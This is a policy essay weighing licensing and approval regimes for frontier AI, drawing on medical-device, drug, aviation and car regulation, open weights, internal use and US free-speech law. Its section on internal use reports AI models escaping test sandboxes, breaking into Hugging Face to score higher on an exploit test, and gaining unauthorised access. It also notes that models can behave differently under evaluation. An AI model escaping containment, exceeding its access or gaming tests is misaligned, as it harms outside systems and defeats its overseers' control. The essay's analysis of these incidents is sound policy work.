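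Neither government separates these decisions from politics. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and part of its purpose is to enforce the Party's limits on speech. In the United States, HPCwire reports that CAISI changed its remit in 2026 to follow Lutnick's directives, and the final conversations were between cabinet members and chief executives. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5% stake, though Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from approving its models and from delaying Anthropic's.

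The record doesn't prove that either consideration affected the outcome. The directive followed a real report from Amazon, officials also restricted OpenAI, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic after it changed its filters. But a government with a grudge might have acted the same way for the first 18 days. The letter Anthropic received gave no reasons that a court or a rival's engineers could check.

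## What approval has cost and what it has bought

Neither China nor the United States has reviewed AI models for long enough to show what approval costs or how much harm it prevents. Governments have regulated medicines, medical devices, aircraft and cars for much longer, and in several ways. Medical devices come closest to an experiment, because for years manufacturers sought approval for the same kinds of implants under quite different systems in Europe and the United States.

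### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

The maker of a high-risk device, such as a heart implant, needs the FDA's approval to sell it in the United States. In Europe, the maker needs certification from a notified body, a private certifier that it chooses and pays. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 that reached Europe first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 that reached the United States first. After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and other differences, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for the Europe-first devices, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 6.2.

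If the 232 devices had had alerts and recalls at the American rate, about 33 of them would have been affected instead of 62. But companies chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their riskier products to Europe. Recalls are also hard to use as a measure of how well a review works, because the FDA reserves its strictest review for the most dangerous kinds of device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of 28,556 American devices, found that 32% of those that had passed the strictest review had a recall within nine years, compared with 13% of those that had passed a lighter one.

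Because of the extra caution, American patients waited longer for devices or went without them. By January 2016, 103 of the 309 devices still had no American approval. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) looked at 27 heart devices and found that the few authorised in America were authorised there three to seven years later than in Europe.

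Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh the safety benefits of approval requirements against the delays they cause. They studied stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery, from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But companies had published a clinical trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those with American approval, and the American trials were nearly five times as large.

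To find out whether the extra trials were useful, Grennan and Town examined European hospitals' purchases of stents that were still in American trials. Doctors gradually used these stents more, and usage varied less from month to month. Stents outside the American trials showed neither pattern, so doctors were apparently learning from the trials and hardly at all from everyday use. Grennan and Town estimate that the best policy would have required 16 or 17 more months of trials than Europe did and would have raised the total benefit from stents by about 4% to 6%. American practice was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europe lost less than these figures imply because its doctors could read the American results.

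The estimate depends heavily on how informative the trials are. If they gave a fifth as much information, the best policy would add at most a month, with almost no benefit. If they gave five times as much, the best policy would add 9 to 12 months and the benefit would more than double. Long reviews are therefore best when tests are moderately informative, because poor tests aren't worth waiting for and excellent ones finish sooner.

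For AI, this is a reason to avoid a long review that relies on today's tests and to collect evidence after release. Grennan and Town found that if doctors could learn as much from everyday use of stents as from trials, no extra trials would be necessary and the total benefit could rise by up to 18%. A company that hosts its own model can record how people use it, which no stent maker could do. However, a faulty stent injures the patient who has it, and the calculation leaves out harm that spreads from person to person, as in an epidemic.

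The device studies provide only limited evidence on who should decide. Europe's private certifiers checked only whether a device was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked. The American results may therefore come from the stricter standard, and a private auditor who applied the same standard might have done as well. Grennan and Town also warn that their results apply least to whether to require any safety testing at all, which is the question most legislators face with AI.

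Secrecy was another weakness of the European system. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, describes a group that asked the makers of 192 devices involved in British safety alerts for details such as the certifier's name and the clinical evidence. Only four supplied them. A hospital choosing between two AI models would have the same difficulty getting such details if auditors reported only to their clients.

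### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The United States has also at times loosened its own rules for some types of device. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares the types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move. Class III is the strictest and normally requires clinical evidence. Class II usually requires a company to show only that its device is much like one already on sale, and Class I generally requires it only to register its factory.

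| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Innovation | Patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% | Patents rose modestly |
| New companies entering | Up about 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No clear change, but possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

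Surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA stopped reviewing the Class II devices. Rogers attributes this mainly to legal liability. In the period he studied, many companies could cite FDA clearance as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when clearance was no longer required. Large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones, then improved their safety research the most. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for another group of devices, whose makers had no such defence to lose, safety didn't change.

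This is some of the best evidence that liability can replace approval, but it comes from familiar products that the FDA had judged safe enough for lighter rules. Rogers finds that newer types of device tended to become more dangerous after the FDA relaxed their rules. The break-even age was about 30 years for a move from Class III to Class II and 63 years for a move from Class II to Class I, far older than any language model. The finding is more useful for models that only do what earlier models have done safely for years, since a regulator could exempt them. It is also a reason not to protect an AI company from lawsuits just because its model has passed a review.

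Approved medical devices continue to change, as AI models do. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The modifications may not have caused the recalls, because devices with problems may need more changes. Even so, a regulator that examined Heron once and ignored its updates would overlook a likely source of problems.

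### Medicines after 1962

The best-known estimate of what is lost by requiring approval comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Since 1938, drug companies had needed to prove that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress required them to prove that it worked as well, and removed the time limit on the FDA's review. Peltzman found that the number of new chemical compounds brought to market fell from about 41 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year after it.

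Other things might have caused the fall, so Peltzman used the size of the drug market and the number of existing drugs to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared each year without the law. He again got 41. He then compared the benefits of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the law had hurt consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their drug purchases.

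His prediction relied on only 15 years of data, in which the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. A comparison with Britain gives it some support, since American introductions fell by about half relative to British ones. But the paper leaves out any effect on drug safety, so its tax measures the cost of requiring proof that drugs work. The bills on frontier AI don't require a company to prove that its model is useful. They are closer to the 1938 rule, which was enough to keep thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market.

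Later economists have supported parts of Peltzman's case. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) cites research on a 1992 reform under which companies paid fees and the FDA promised faster reviews. In that research, patients gained a good deal from the speed and lost little safety. Grennan and Town reached the opposite conclusion, although they studied a different product, stents, in a different period.

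Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, suggest that the FDA can be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Its usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, they calculate that the best figure would be 27.9%. For prostate cancer, it would be 1.2%, which is stricter than the FDA's standard. An AI regulator that held a translation model and a virology model to the same standard would probably be too strict with the first and too lenient with the second.

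A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on each generic drug, a cheap copy of a medicine already in use, but nothing happened if the agency was late. By 2015 the median approval took 42 months, according to Mulligan, even though manufacturers had been paying extra fees since 2012 to speed up reviews. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73 after 2017, when a new commissioner made competition a priority. A 60-day limit for AI models could fail in the same way unless the law specifies what happens when the regulator misses it.

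Mulligan describes another harm of approval that studies usually ignore. While people waited for COVID-19 vaccines, many took unproven remedies that the FDA didn't control. If a regulator delayed Heron, some of its customers might similarly turn to a downloaded model that nobody had reviewed, and the delay would then make them less safe.

### Boeing, breast implants and cars

Aviation is the usual example of approval that works. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Pilot training and the investigation of past accidents deserve much of the credit, but the Federal Aviation Administration also has to certify every new aircraft design.

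The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development without FAA specialists fully understanding the change. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten of these employees reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and it stayed out of American service for 20 months.

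The Boeing case applies quite directly to AI. An agency that can't hire enough specialists has to borrow them from the company, as CAISI already does. Larkfield's engineers might then test Heron in the regulator's name, and a late change to the filters might escape review. Boeing at least had decades of agreed engineering standards to work from, which AI developers lack. The crashes are a reason to give a regulator its own experts, and to worry about a licence issued by a regulator without them.

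Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and around 300,000 women received them. TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier, inspected the company repeatedly, but it announced its visits, and PIP staff hid the silicone beforehand. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptures. The EU's highest court later ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, although it had to act if it saw signs of a problem. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory.

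An AI auditor that read only the documents Larkfield prepared would be just as easy to deceive. To prevent that, it would need to choose its own tests, see the raw results and check that customers were getting the version it had tested. The American regulator, the FDA, did somewhat better with PIP. Its inspectors visited the factory in 2000 and found serious faults in the way PIP made another type of implant. The fraud shows that a certificate is worth little if the company controls what the certifier sees, though one case can't show that public inspectors are better in general.

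American car makers certify their own vehicles. The government writes the safety standards, buys some cars to test, and can order a recall. Deaths per mile have fallen by about three-quarters since the system began in 1966, though better roads, seat belts and less drunk driving also contributed. The system's main weakness is that a recall depends on somebody reporting the defect. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for about a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014, and the company's compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

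A car maker needs a government certificate covering exhaust emissions before it can sell a new car model. Volkswagen got certificates for about half a million American diesel cars by writing software that recognised the official test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Independent researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. Prior approval did not protect against a product that behaved differently during the test, and AI models can also behave differently when tested.

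Self-certification would suit AI better than cars in one respect, because a company can repair or withdraw a hosted model within hours, while car owners may ignore a recall for years. But car makers certify measurable things, such as how far a steering column moves in a crash, and no comparable list of measurements exists for frontier models. Relying on recalls also means assuming that the early accidents will be small.

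### How long a review would hold up a model

No current bill would make an AI review last for years, as the aircraft reviews Castro cites do, so it is more useful to compare a review's length with the time between model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, followed by GPT-6 and then GPT-6.2 in November, so its releases were about two months apart on average.

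| Length of review | Compared with a five-month gap | Compared with a two-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20% | 50% |
| 60 days | 40% | 100% |
| Six months | 120% | 300% |

If a regulator can examine several models at once, new models reach the public later but just as often, even when a review takes longer than the gap between models. If a company finishes a model every two months and each review takes six, three of its models will always be under review, and the public will always be three models behind. If the regulator could examine only one at a time, the company would have to skip two of every three models. The number of examiners can therefore matter as much as the legal deadline.

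Suppose Larkfield releases a new model every five months, and each is worth $200 million a month more to society than the last. A review that delays each release by one month costs society an average of $40 million a month, or $480 million a year, and a six-month review costs about $2.9 billion a year. These figures assume that every model is safe, and any harm that a review prevents would offset them.

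The delay would affect the public more than it would affect Larkfield's research. Unless the rule also covered internal use, Larkfield's staff could use the model to build the next one during a six-month review, while everyone else, including the people defending hospitals and banks from cyberattacks, waited for access. Giving some defenders early access would reduce this disadvantage, but someone would have to decide who gets it.

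Foreign competition also makes long reviews more damaging than short ones. If foreign developers are five months behind, a 30-day review uses up a fifth of Larkfield's lead, whereas a six-month review gives them time to overtake it in other countries. In the United States, the effect depends on whether the rule also makes foreign companies wait before selling to Americans, but nobody could enforce that wait for models people download.

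### What compliance costs and who escapes it

Opponents of approval often mention compliance costs, but good estimates for frontier models are scarce. Castro, for example, gives no figure. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the AI Act's requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together, these costs are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate is for products such as recruitment software and predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

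Medical devices give a rough upper figure for the cost of approval. Rogers cites a survey of 204 companies, mostly young ones, in which the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements was $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. The regulator's fee is the smaller part of this. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval is the experiments a company must carry out beforehand, many of which a careful company would do anyway.

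If a frontier review also cost $75 million, it would take less than 2% of the $4 billion Larkfield spends on AI each year, but more than a third of the budget of a start-up that spends $200 million a year. Waiting would hurt the start-up even more. If it had $300 million in the bank and spent $25 million a month, it would use up half its money during a six-month review, before its first sale. Larkfield could live on income from its older models during that time.

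Revenue thresholds, such as the $500 million in the three state laws, exist largely to prevent this. They exempt universities and most start-ups, but also rich laboratories that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $3 billion within a year without offering a product. A rule based only on training compute would cover a laboratory like this if it trained a large enough model, but it would also cover a much poorer laboratory that did the same.

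A revenue threshold also makes costs rise abruptly. If the extra duties cost $30 million a year, a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would lose money by growing. Duties that increased in several steps would reduce this problem, as the tiers in the FRONTIER Act partly do.

### Whether licensing protects the established companies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have argued since 2023 that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. They think this could increase the danger, because a flaw in a dominant model would affect everything built on it. Other critics say that concentration is the purpose. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023 of using fear of AI to lobby for rules that would shut out open models. Meta was releasing open models at the time,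 so it had its own interest in opposing such rules.

The evidence that licensing would favour large companies is fairly strong. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American drug companies with British ones to isolate the effect of the FDA's rules. Small American companies had a severe loss of research productivity, while the largest lost only a little and apparently gained overall because they had fewer competitors. Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices by moving them from Class III to Class II, applications from the companies with the least experience of its reviews rose by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

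None of this shows that the large companies controlled the FDA, because a regulator can give them an advantage without intending to. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) presents a mathematical model of a regulator that treats every company alike and cares only about its reputation for protecting consumers. Because approval is hard to take back and waiting brings more information about a product, the regulator approves only when it has little left to learn. It already knows a lot about large companies that have applied many times, so it decides on their products sooner, even if their safety record is below average. The first product for a particular disease also gets approved faster than later ones, including better ones, because patients are pressing for a treatment.

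The same thing could easily happen in AI. CAISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and knows their models, their safeguards and their staff. A newcomer with an equally safe model would have more to explain and would probably wait longer. If so, replacing a biased official with an honest one wouldn't help much. The newcomer would need published tests it could run in advance, and perhaps free technical help from the agency.

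The largest developers don't act as though they want licences. Altman asked for them in 2023 but opposed them two years later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that announced in 2025 that it had more than $100 million to spend against restrictive AI laws. Anthropic's draft bill would leave it to a court to block a model. These companies have more consistently sought one federal law in place of many state laws. A large company that had opposed a licensing agency could still try to capture it once the agency could delay the company's products.

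Supporters of licensing reply that the cost of training already keeps most companies out of frontier AI, so a permit would add little to the barrier. This argument is convincing for a company that has to spend $1 billion on computing, but much less so for one that finds a way to match Larkfield's models for $50 million. Such a company is the competitor Larkfield has most reason to fear. It could avoid the permit by staying below the threshold, unless legislators lowered it to cover models like its own.

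Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, because officials can get to know them all and notice when one breaks the rules. Fewer rivals might also mean less pressure to release a model early. But if there are only three developers, the regulator can't withdraw one's licence without removing a third of the supply, and it will depend on the same three for much of its expertise. The FAA was in a similar position with Boeing, the only American maker of large passenger jets.

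## Models that a release rule misses

A regulator with its own experts would still see only the models that companies ask it to approve. Larkfield's staff could start using Heron in early March, three months before the planned launch, and they might use later models without releasing them. A developer in another country can publish a model without asking an American regulator, and anyone who downloads it can change it.

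### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that this happened while OpenAI was testing what the models could do. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) adds that the test measured how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, and that they took information from Hugging Face that helped them score higher. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without saying who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible.

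A release permit would have come too late to stop the unreleased model, because the accident happened during a test before its release. Approval requires tests, so a law that requires more of them without setting security standards for how developers run them could make such accidents more common. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors the agents on its internal coding platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system, which it doesn't monitor by default.

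There had been earlier cases. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after the model escaped its sandbox, a software enclosure meant to contain it. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had gained unauthorised access while in internal use. The company realised this after the model emailed one of its researchers. In their September letter, ARI and its allies complained that AI companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

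### What the law says about internal use

A developer's own copy of a model can be more dangerous than the one it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model run code on company servers or start training runs. Nobody outside the company sees the results, so no customer complaints or news reports alert a regulator. Developers also tend to use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the evaluator Apollo Research expects companies to do the same with the most advanced future systems (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025).

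Most of the laws and bills cover internal use to some extent, but few let anyone outside the company stop it.

| Law or bill | What it requires for internal use | Who could stop that use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents, if the Act applies | Uncertain |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A review of risk assessments before "extensive" use, and regular confidential summaries | The developer |
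| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Code, data and weights, if the Department of Energy asks for them | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A framework that covers the decision to use a model internally, and reports of catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests by government evaluators beforehand | CAISI could restrict how the company develops models |

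Kwon and Casper think the EU Act probably covers most internal use within the EU, because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service for itself, though no court has tested this reading. For a model that never reaches the market, they expect the AI Office to get mainly the general framework, without the detailed Model Report. California and New York don't define "extensive" use, and the summaries they require needn't include the underlying test data. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill forbids developers that don't cooperate from deploying models, but defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company.

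According to Booth, no law governs the security of internal deployments. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights from theft, which is a different problem from containing a model. They must also describe how they handle the risk that a model gets around their oversight, but the law sets no standard for containing it.

Booth reports that OpenAI wasn't legally required to disclose the July break-in either. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version that New York's legislature first passed would have required disclosure. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that the June draft of the federal law, unlike the state laws, didn't require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. The U.S. House text of the July FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident by itself, so a similar break-in would probably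 count.

### A licence to develop

If Larkfield had needed a licence before training Heron, the regulator would first of all have known that the company planned to train it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with the power to demand documents. A regulator can use this power only if it knows that a company has a covered model, but when the model is private, the regulator may need the documents to find that out. New York's register of developers lists companies but not the models they run.

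The regulator could also set security conditions before anyone tested the model, such as requiring Larkfield to monitor all its test systems and disconnect the most dangerous tests from the internet. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". Instead of relying on them, nuclear operators often cut the physical connection to the internet. Disconnecting tests would make some of them less realistic, since an attacker's model would be online, but a developer could reserve isolation for its most capable models.

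A development licence could also cover gradual changes to a model. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, but the company never has to report this if it treats each change as minor. The licence could require new tests after a fixed amount of further training, or whenever the model gains access to more sensitive systems.

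The disadvantage is that the regulator would have to get involved in ordinary research. Developers start and abandon many training runs, and Kwon and Casper warn that a rule drawn too broadly could discourage useful experiments. Limiting the licence to very large runs would avoid much of this. The regulator would still be judging a model that doesn't exist yet, so it could assess Larkfield's security more reliably than Heron's future abilities. Checking security would still have been useful in July, when the weakness was in the containment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thinks people should also prepare for models that even the best containment can't hold.

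### Open weights

If Larkfield published Heron's weights on 1 June, the filters would stay on Larkfield's computers, and users could train the model to stop refusing. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. Heron's rate of 2 successful attacks in 100 would therefore no longer matter. The relevant test would be of Heron without its filters, the version that Larkfield's biologists found dangerous.

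It would also become harder to establish who was responsible. If somebody retrained Heron to be better at virology and posted the new version under a false name, no company would monitor that version, repair it or answer for it in court. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Larkfield couldn't do this to copies on other people's computers. Unless the bill made an exception for such copies, it could in effect prohibit open frontier models.

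Supporters of stricter review argue that the regulator gets only one chance with open weights. That is why publishing Heron's weights lowered the break-even probability for a two-month review from 17% to 2%. The July FRONTIER Act treats open weights slightly differently, listing their release as an example of a "substantial modification". A company that published the weights of a model already on sale would therefore have to issue a new report on its risks, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

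Opponents reply that strict review would end open publication of the most capable models, because no developer can show that every future version of its model will be safe. Outside researchers would lose the chance to examine how these models work, which they can't do through a chat window. Open models also let a hospital keep patient records on site, because it can run the model on its own computers. They give customers a cheaper alternative as well. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Ergo, Amazon's new open model, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

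The best open models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the best closed ones. This lag makes a limited review easier to defend, because by the time an open model reaches a new level of ability, people have usually had some experience with a closed model at that level that reviewers can use as evidence. If the closed model has caused no serious harm even with weak safeguards, there is less reason to delay the open one. Review would matter most for the first open model with a particular dangerous ability, and developers could release most other open models without it.

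A developer that publishes its model's weights might also be able to pass such a review. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model still lacked most of that knowledge after they retrained it on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. It could still use dangerous information that someone gave it in a prompt, and the method may not work as well for larger models that can reason their way to missing facts. Even so, a regulator could ask developers to filter their training data this way instead of keeping the weights private.

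### Models published abroad

An American law can apply to a foreign company that does business in the United States. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post on the June draft, notes that nothing in the draft limits it to American developers and asks whether it would cover DeepSeek. The July FRONTIER Act covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that sold Americans access to its models, if it had trained a large enough one. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a company that only posted free weights on a server in China, and a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

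In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company's chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights. The United States could forbid cloud companies to host an unapproved foreign model, or forbid hospitals and power companies to use it. Such orders would reduce careless use by people who obey the law, but would do little to stop a terrorist from downloading the weights from a foreign site.

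If the United States blocks one of its own models, it can gain time only for abilities that foreign open models still lack. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7, for example, could already find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report on Fable 5. CAISI can at least download and test any open model without the developer's cooperation, and warn the companies that need to repair their software.

The Chinese government has more control over what Chinese developers publish, and it may soon use that control. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through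 open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft wouldn't recall any model that people can already download. But the developer of a new open model that relied on a restricted technology might need Beijing's permission to publish it abroad. That would put a government check on some of the world's best open models for the first time. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But officials could also refuse a licence because they wanted to keep a valuable model in China, or grant one for a dangerous model because it would help Chinese companies win customers. An American regulator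 couldn't rely on the Chinese review unless it knew what the reviewers had tested.

### Altered models and cheaper training

Somebody also has to decide when a changed model needs a new review. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so its threshold would be about 7 × 10^25. A group with 100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform about 7 × 10^21 operations in 50 hours. That is only one ten-thousandth of the threshold, but it could be enough to remove Heron's refusals. The Commission's test can identify companies that have built something substantially new, but it would miss most attempts to make a model more dangerous.

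Read literally, the July FRONTIER Act would cover too many models, because it adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. A student who retrained Heron's published weights for an hour might then have a model above 10^26 operations, count as a frontier developer and have to publish a risk report. A narrower reading would count only the student's own computing, but then a company that turned Heron into a virology specialist might have no duties either. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for which modifications are substantial. Criteria based on what the modified model can do would work better than either reading. A developer could run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities after each update and request a full review only if the results had clearly changed.

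Hosted models are easier to deal with. If Larkfield lets customers fine-tune Heron on its own computers, it can inspect their training data and test the resulting models. The FRONTIER Act would treat introducing such a service as another possible substantial modification, so Larkfield might have to assess the risk before customers began fine-tuning.

A developer can also train a capable model from scratch without reaching the threshold. The number of operations used in training is roughly 6 × the number of parameters used per token × the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that competed with leading American ones, therefore took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

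The problem grows each year as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, another developer could match Heron with 10^26 operations after one year, and so stay outside the three American state laws. After a little over four years, it would need less than the EU's 10^25. Developers can reduce the computing needed even faster by training a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider gains in efficiency when they review its threshold, but they may only raise it, even though such gains are a reason to lower it. Lowering it would bring in many harmless models, so a rule would eventually need to select models by their abilities as well as their size.

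### Consequences for each regime

| | Free release with liability | Self-assessment | Independent verification | Approval by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Applies without a release, but someone has to sue | The developer must assess a model before staff use it | The auditor must work inside the company all year | Needs a licence to train or use a model |
| Open weights | Victims may be unable to find the culprit or blame the developer | The developer must test the model without safeguards | The auditor can check the original but not later copies | The regulator has one chance to refuse |
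| Models published abroad | Courts may be unable to collect damages | A foreign developer may ignore the duty | Auditors need the developer's cooperation for closed models | The regulator can block local services but not downloads |
| Altered and cheaper models | The person responsible may have little money | Small developers often fall outside the law | Small developers rarely have to hire an auditor | The regulator needs tests of ability to find the models |

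Liability works comparatively well for accidents during internal use, because LASST and California could sue OpenAI without waiting for a release. Legislators could extend each of the other three regimes to cover internal use. A permit that covered only release would delay the public's access to Heron but not Larkfield's own use of it.

The case for requiring approval is strongest for open weights, but a regulator can stop only the developers under its jurisdiction, and only until someone else matches the model. If foreign open models were six months behind Heron, stopping Larkfield from publishing the weights would give the government about six months to prepare for a model that anyone could download. It could use that time to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, since someone trying to make a virus might still need to buy from them.

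## Whether US law allows a permit requirement

A rule that kept Heron's weights off the internet for six months would restrict what Larkfield can publish, and American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Most leading developers are American, so these courts could decide how many of the most advanced models a permit system can cover. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits what Congress can require. Separately, an agency can block a model only if Congress has given it that power.

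### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume that it is unlawful, even where the government could punish the same words after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts usually read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop a magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

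*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI rules might fare in court, distinguishes outright bans on publication from permit systems, which courts sometimes allow if the procedure protects the speaker. For example, the government already reviews books by former national security officials before publication, although Castro points out that even this narrow system has caused years of disputes over delays.

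### The cases on code and permits

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed a licence because export rules treated encryption as a weapon. A federal court held in 1996 that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. An appeal court agreed in 1999 by two judges to one, and the majority objected that the licensing officials had no clear standards, no firm deadline and no court to check their decisions. The ruling did not cover object code, the version a computer runs. It isn't binding, because the full appeal court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

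Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 another appeal court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for controlling it. Later courts have often relied on the second point. In 2001, for example, an appeal court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did.

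The government can sometimes require a permit even for speech. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's censors, who would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out the safeguards such a system needs. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film, and the court must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards for refusing a permit.

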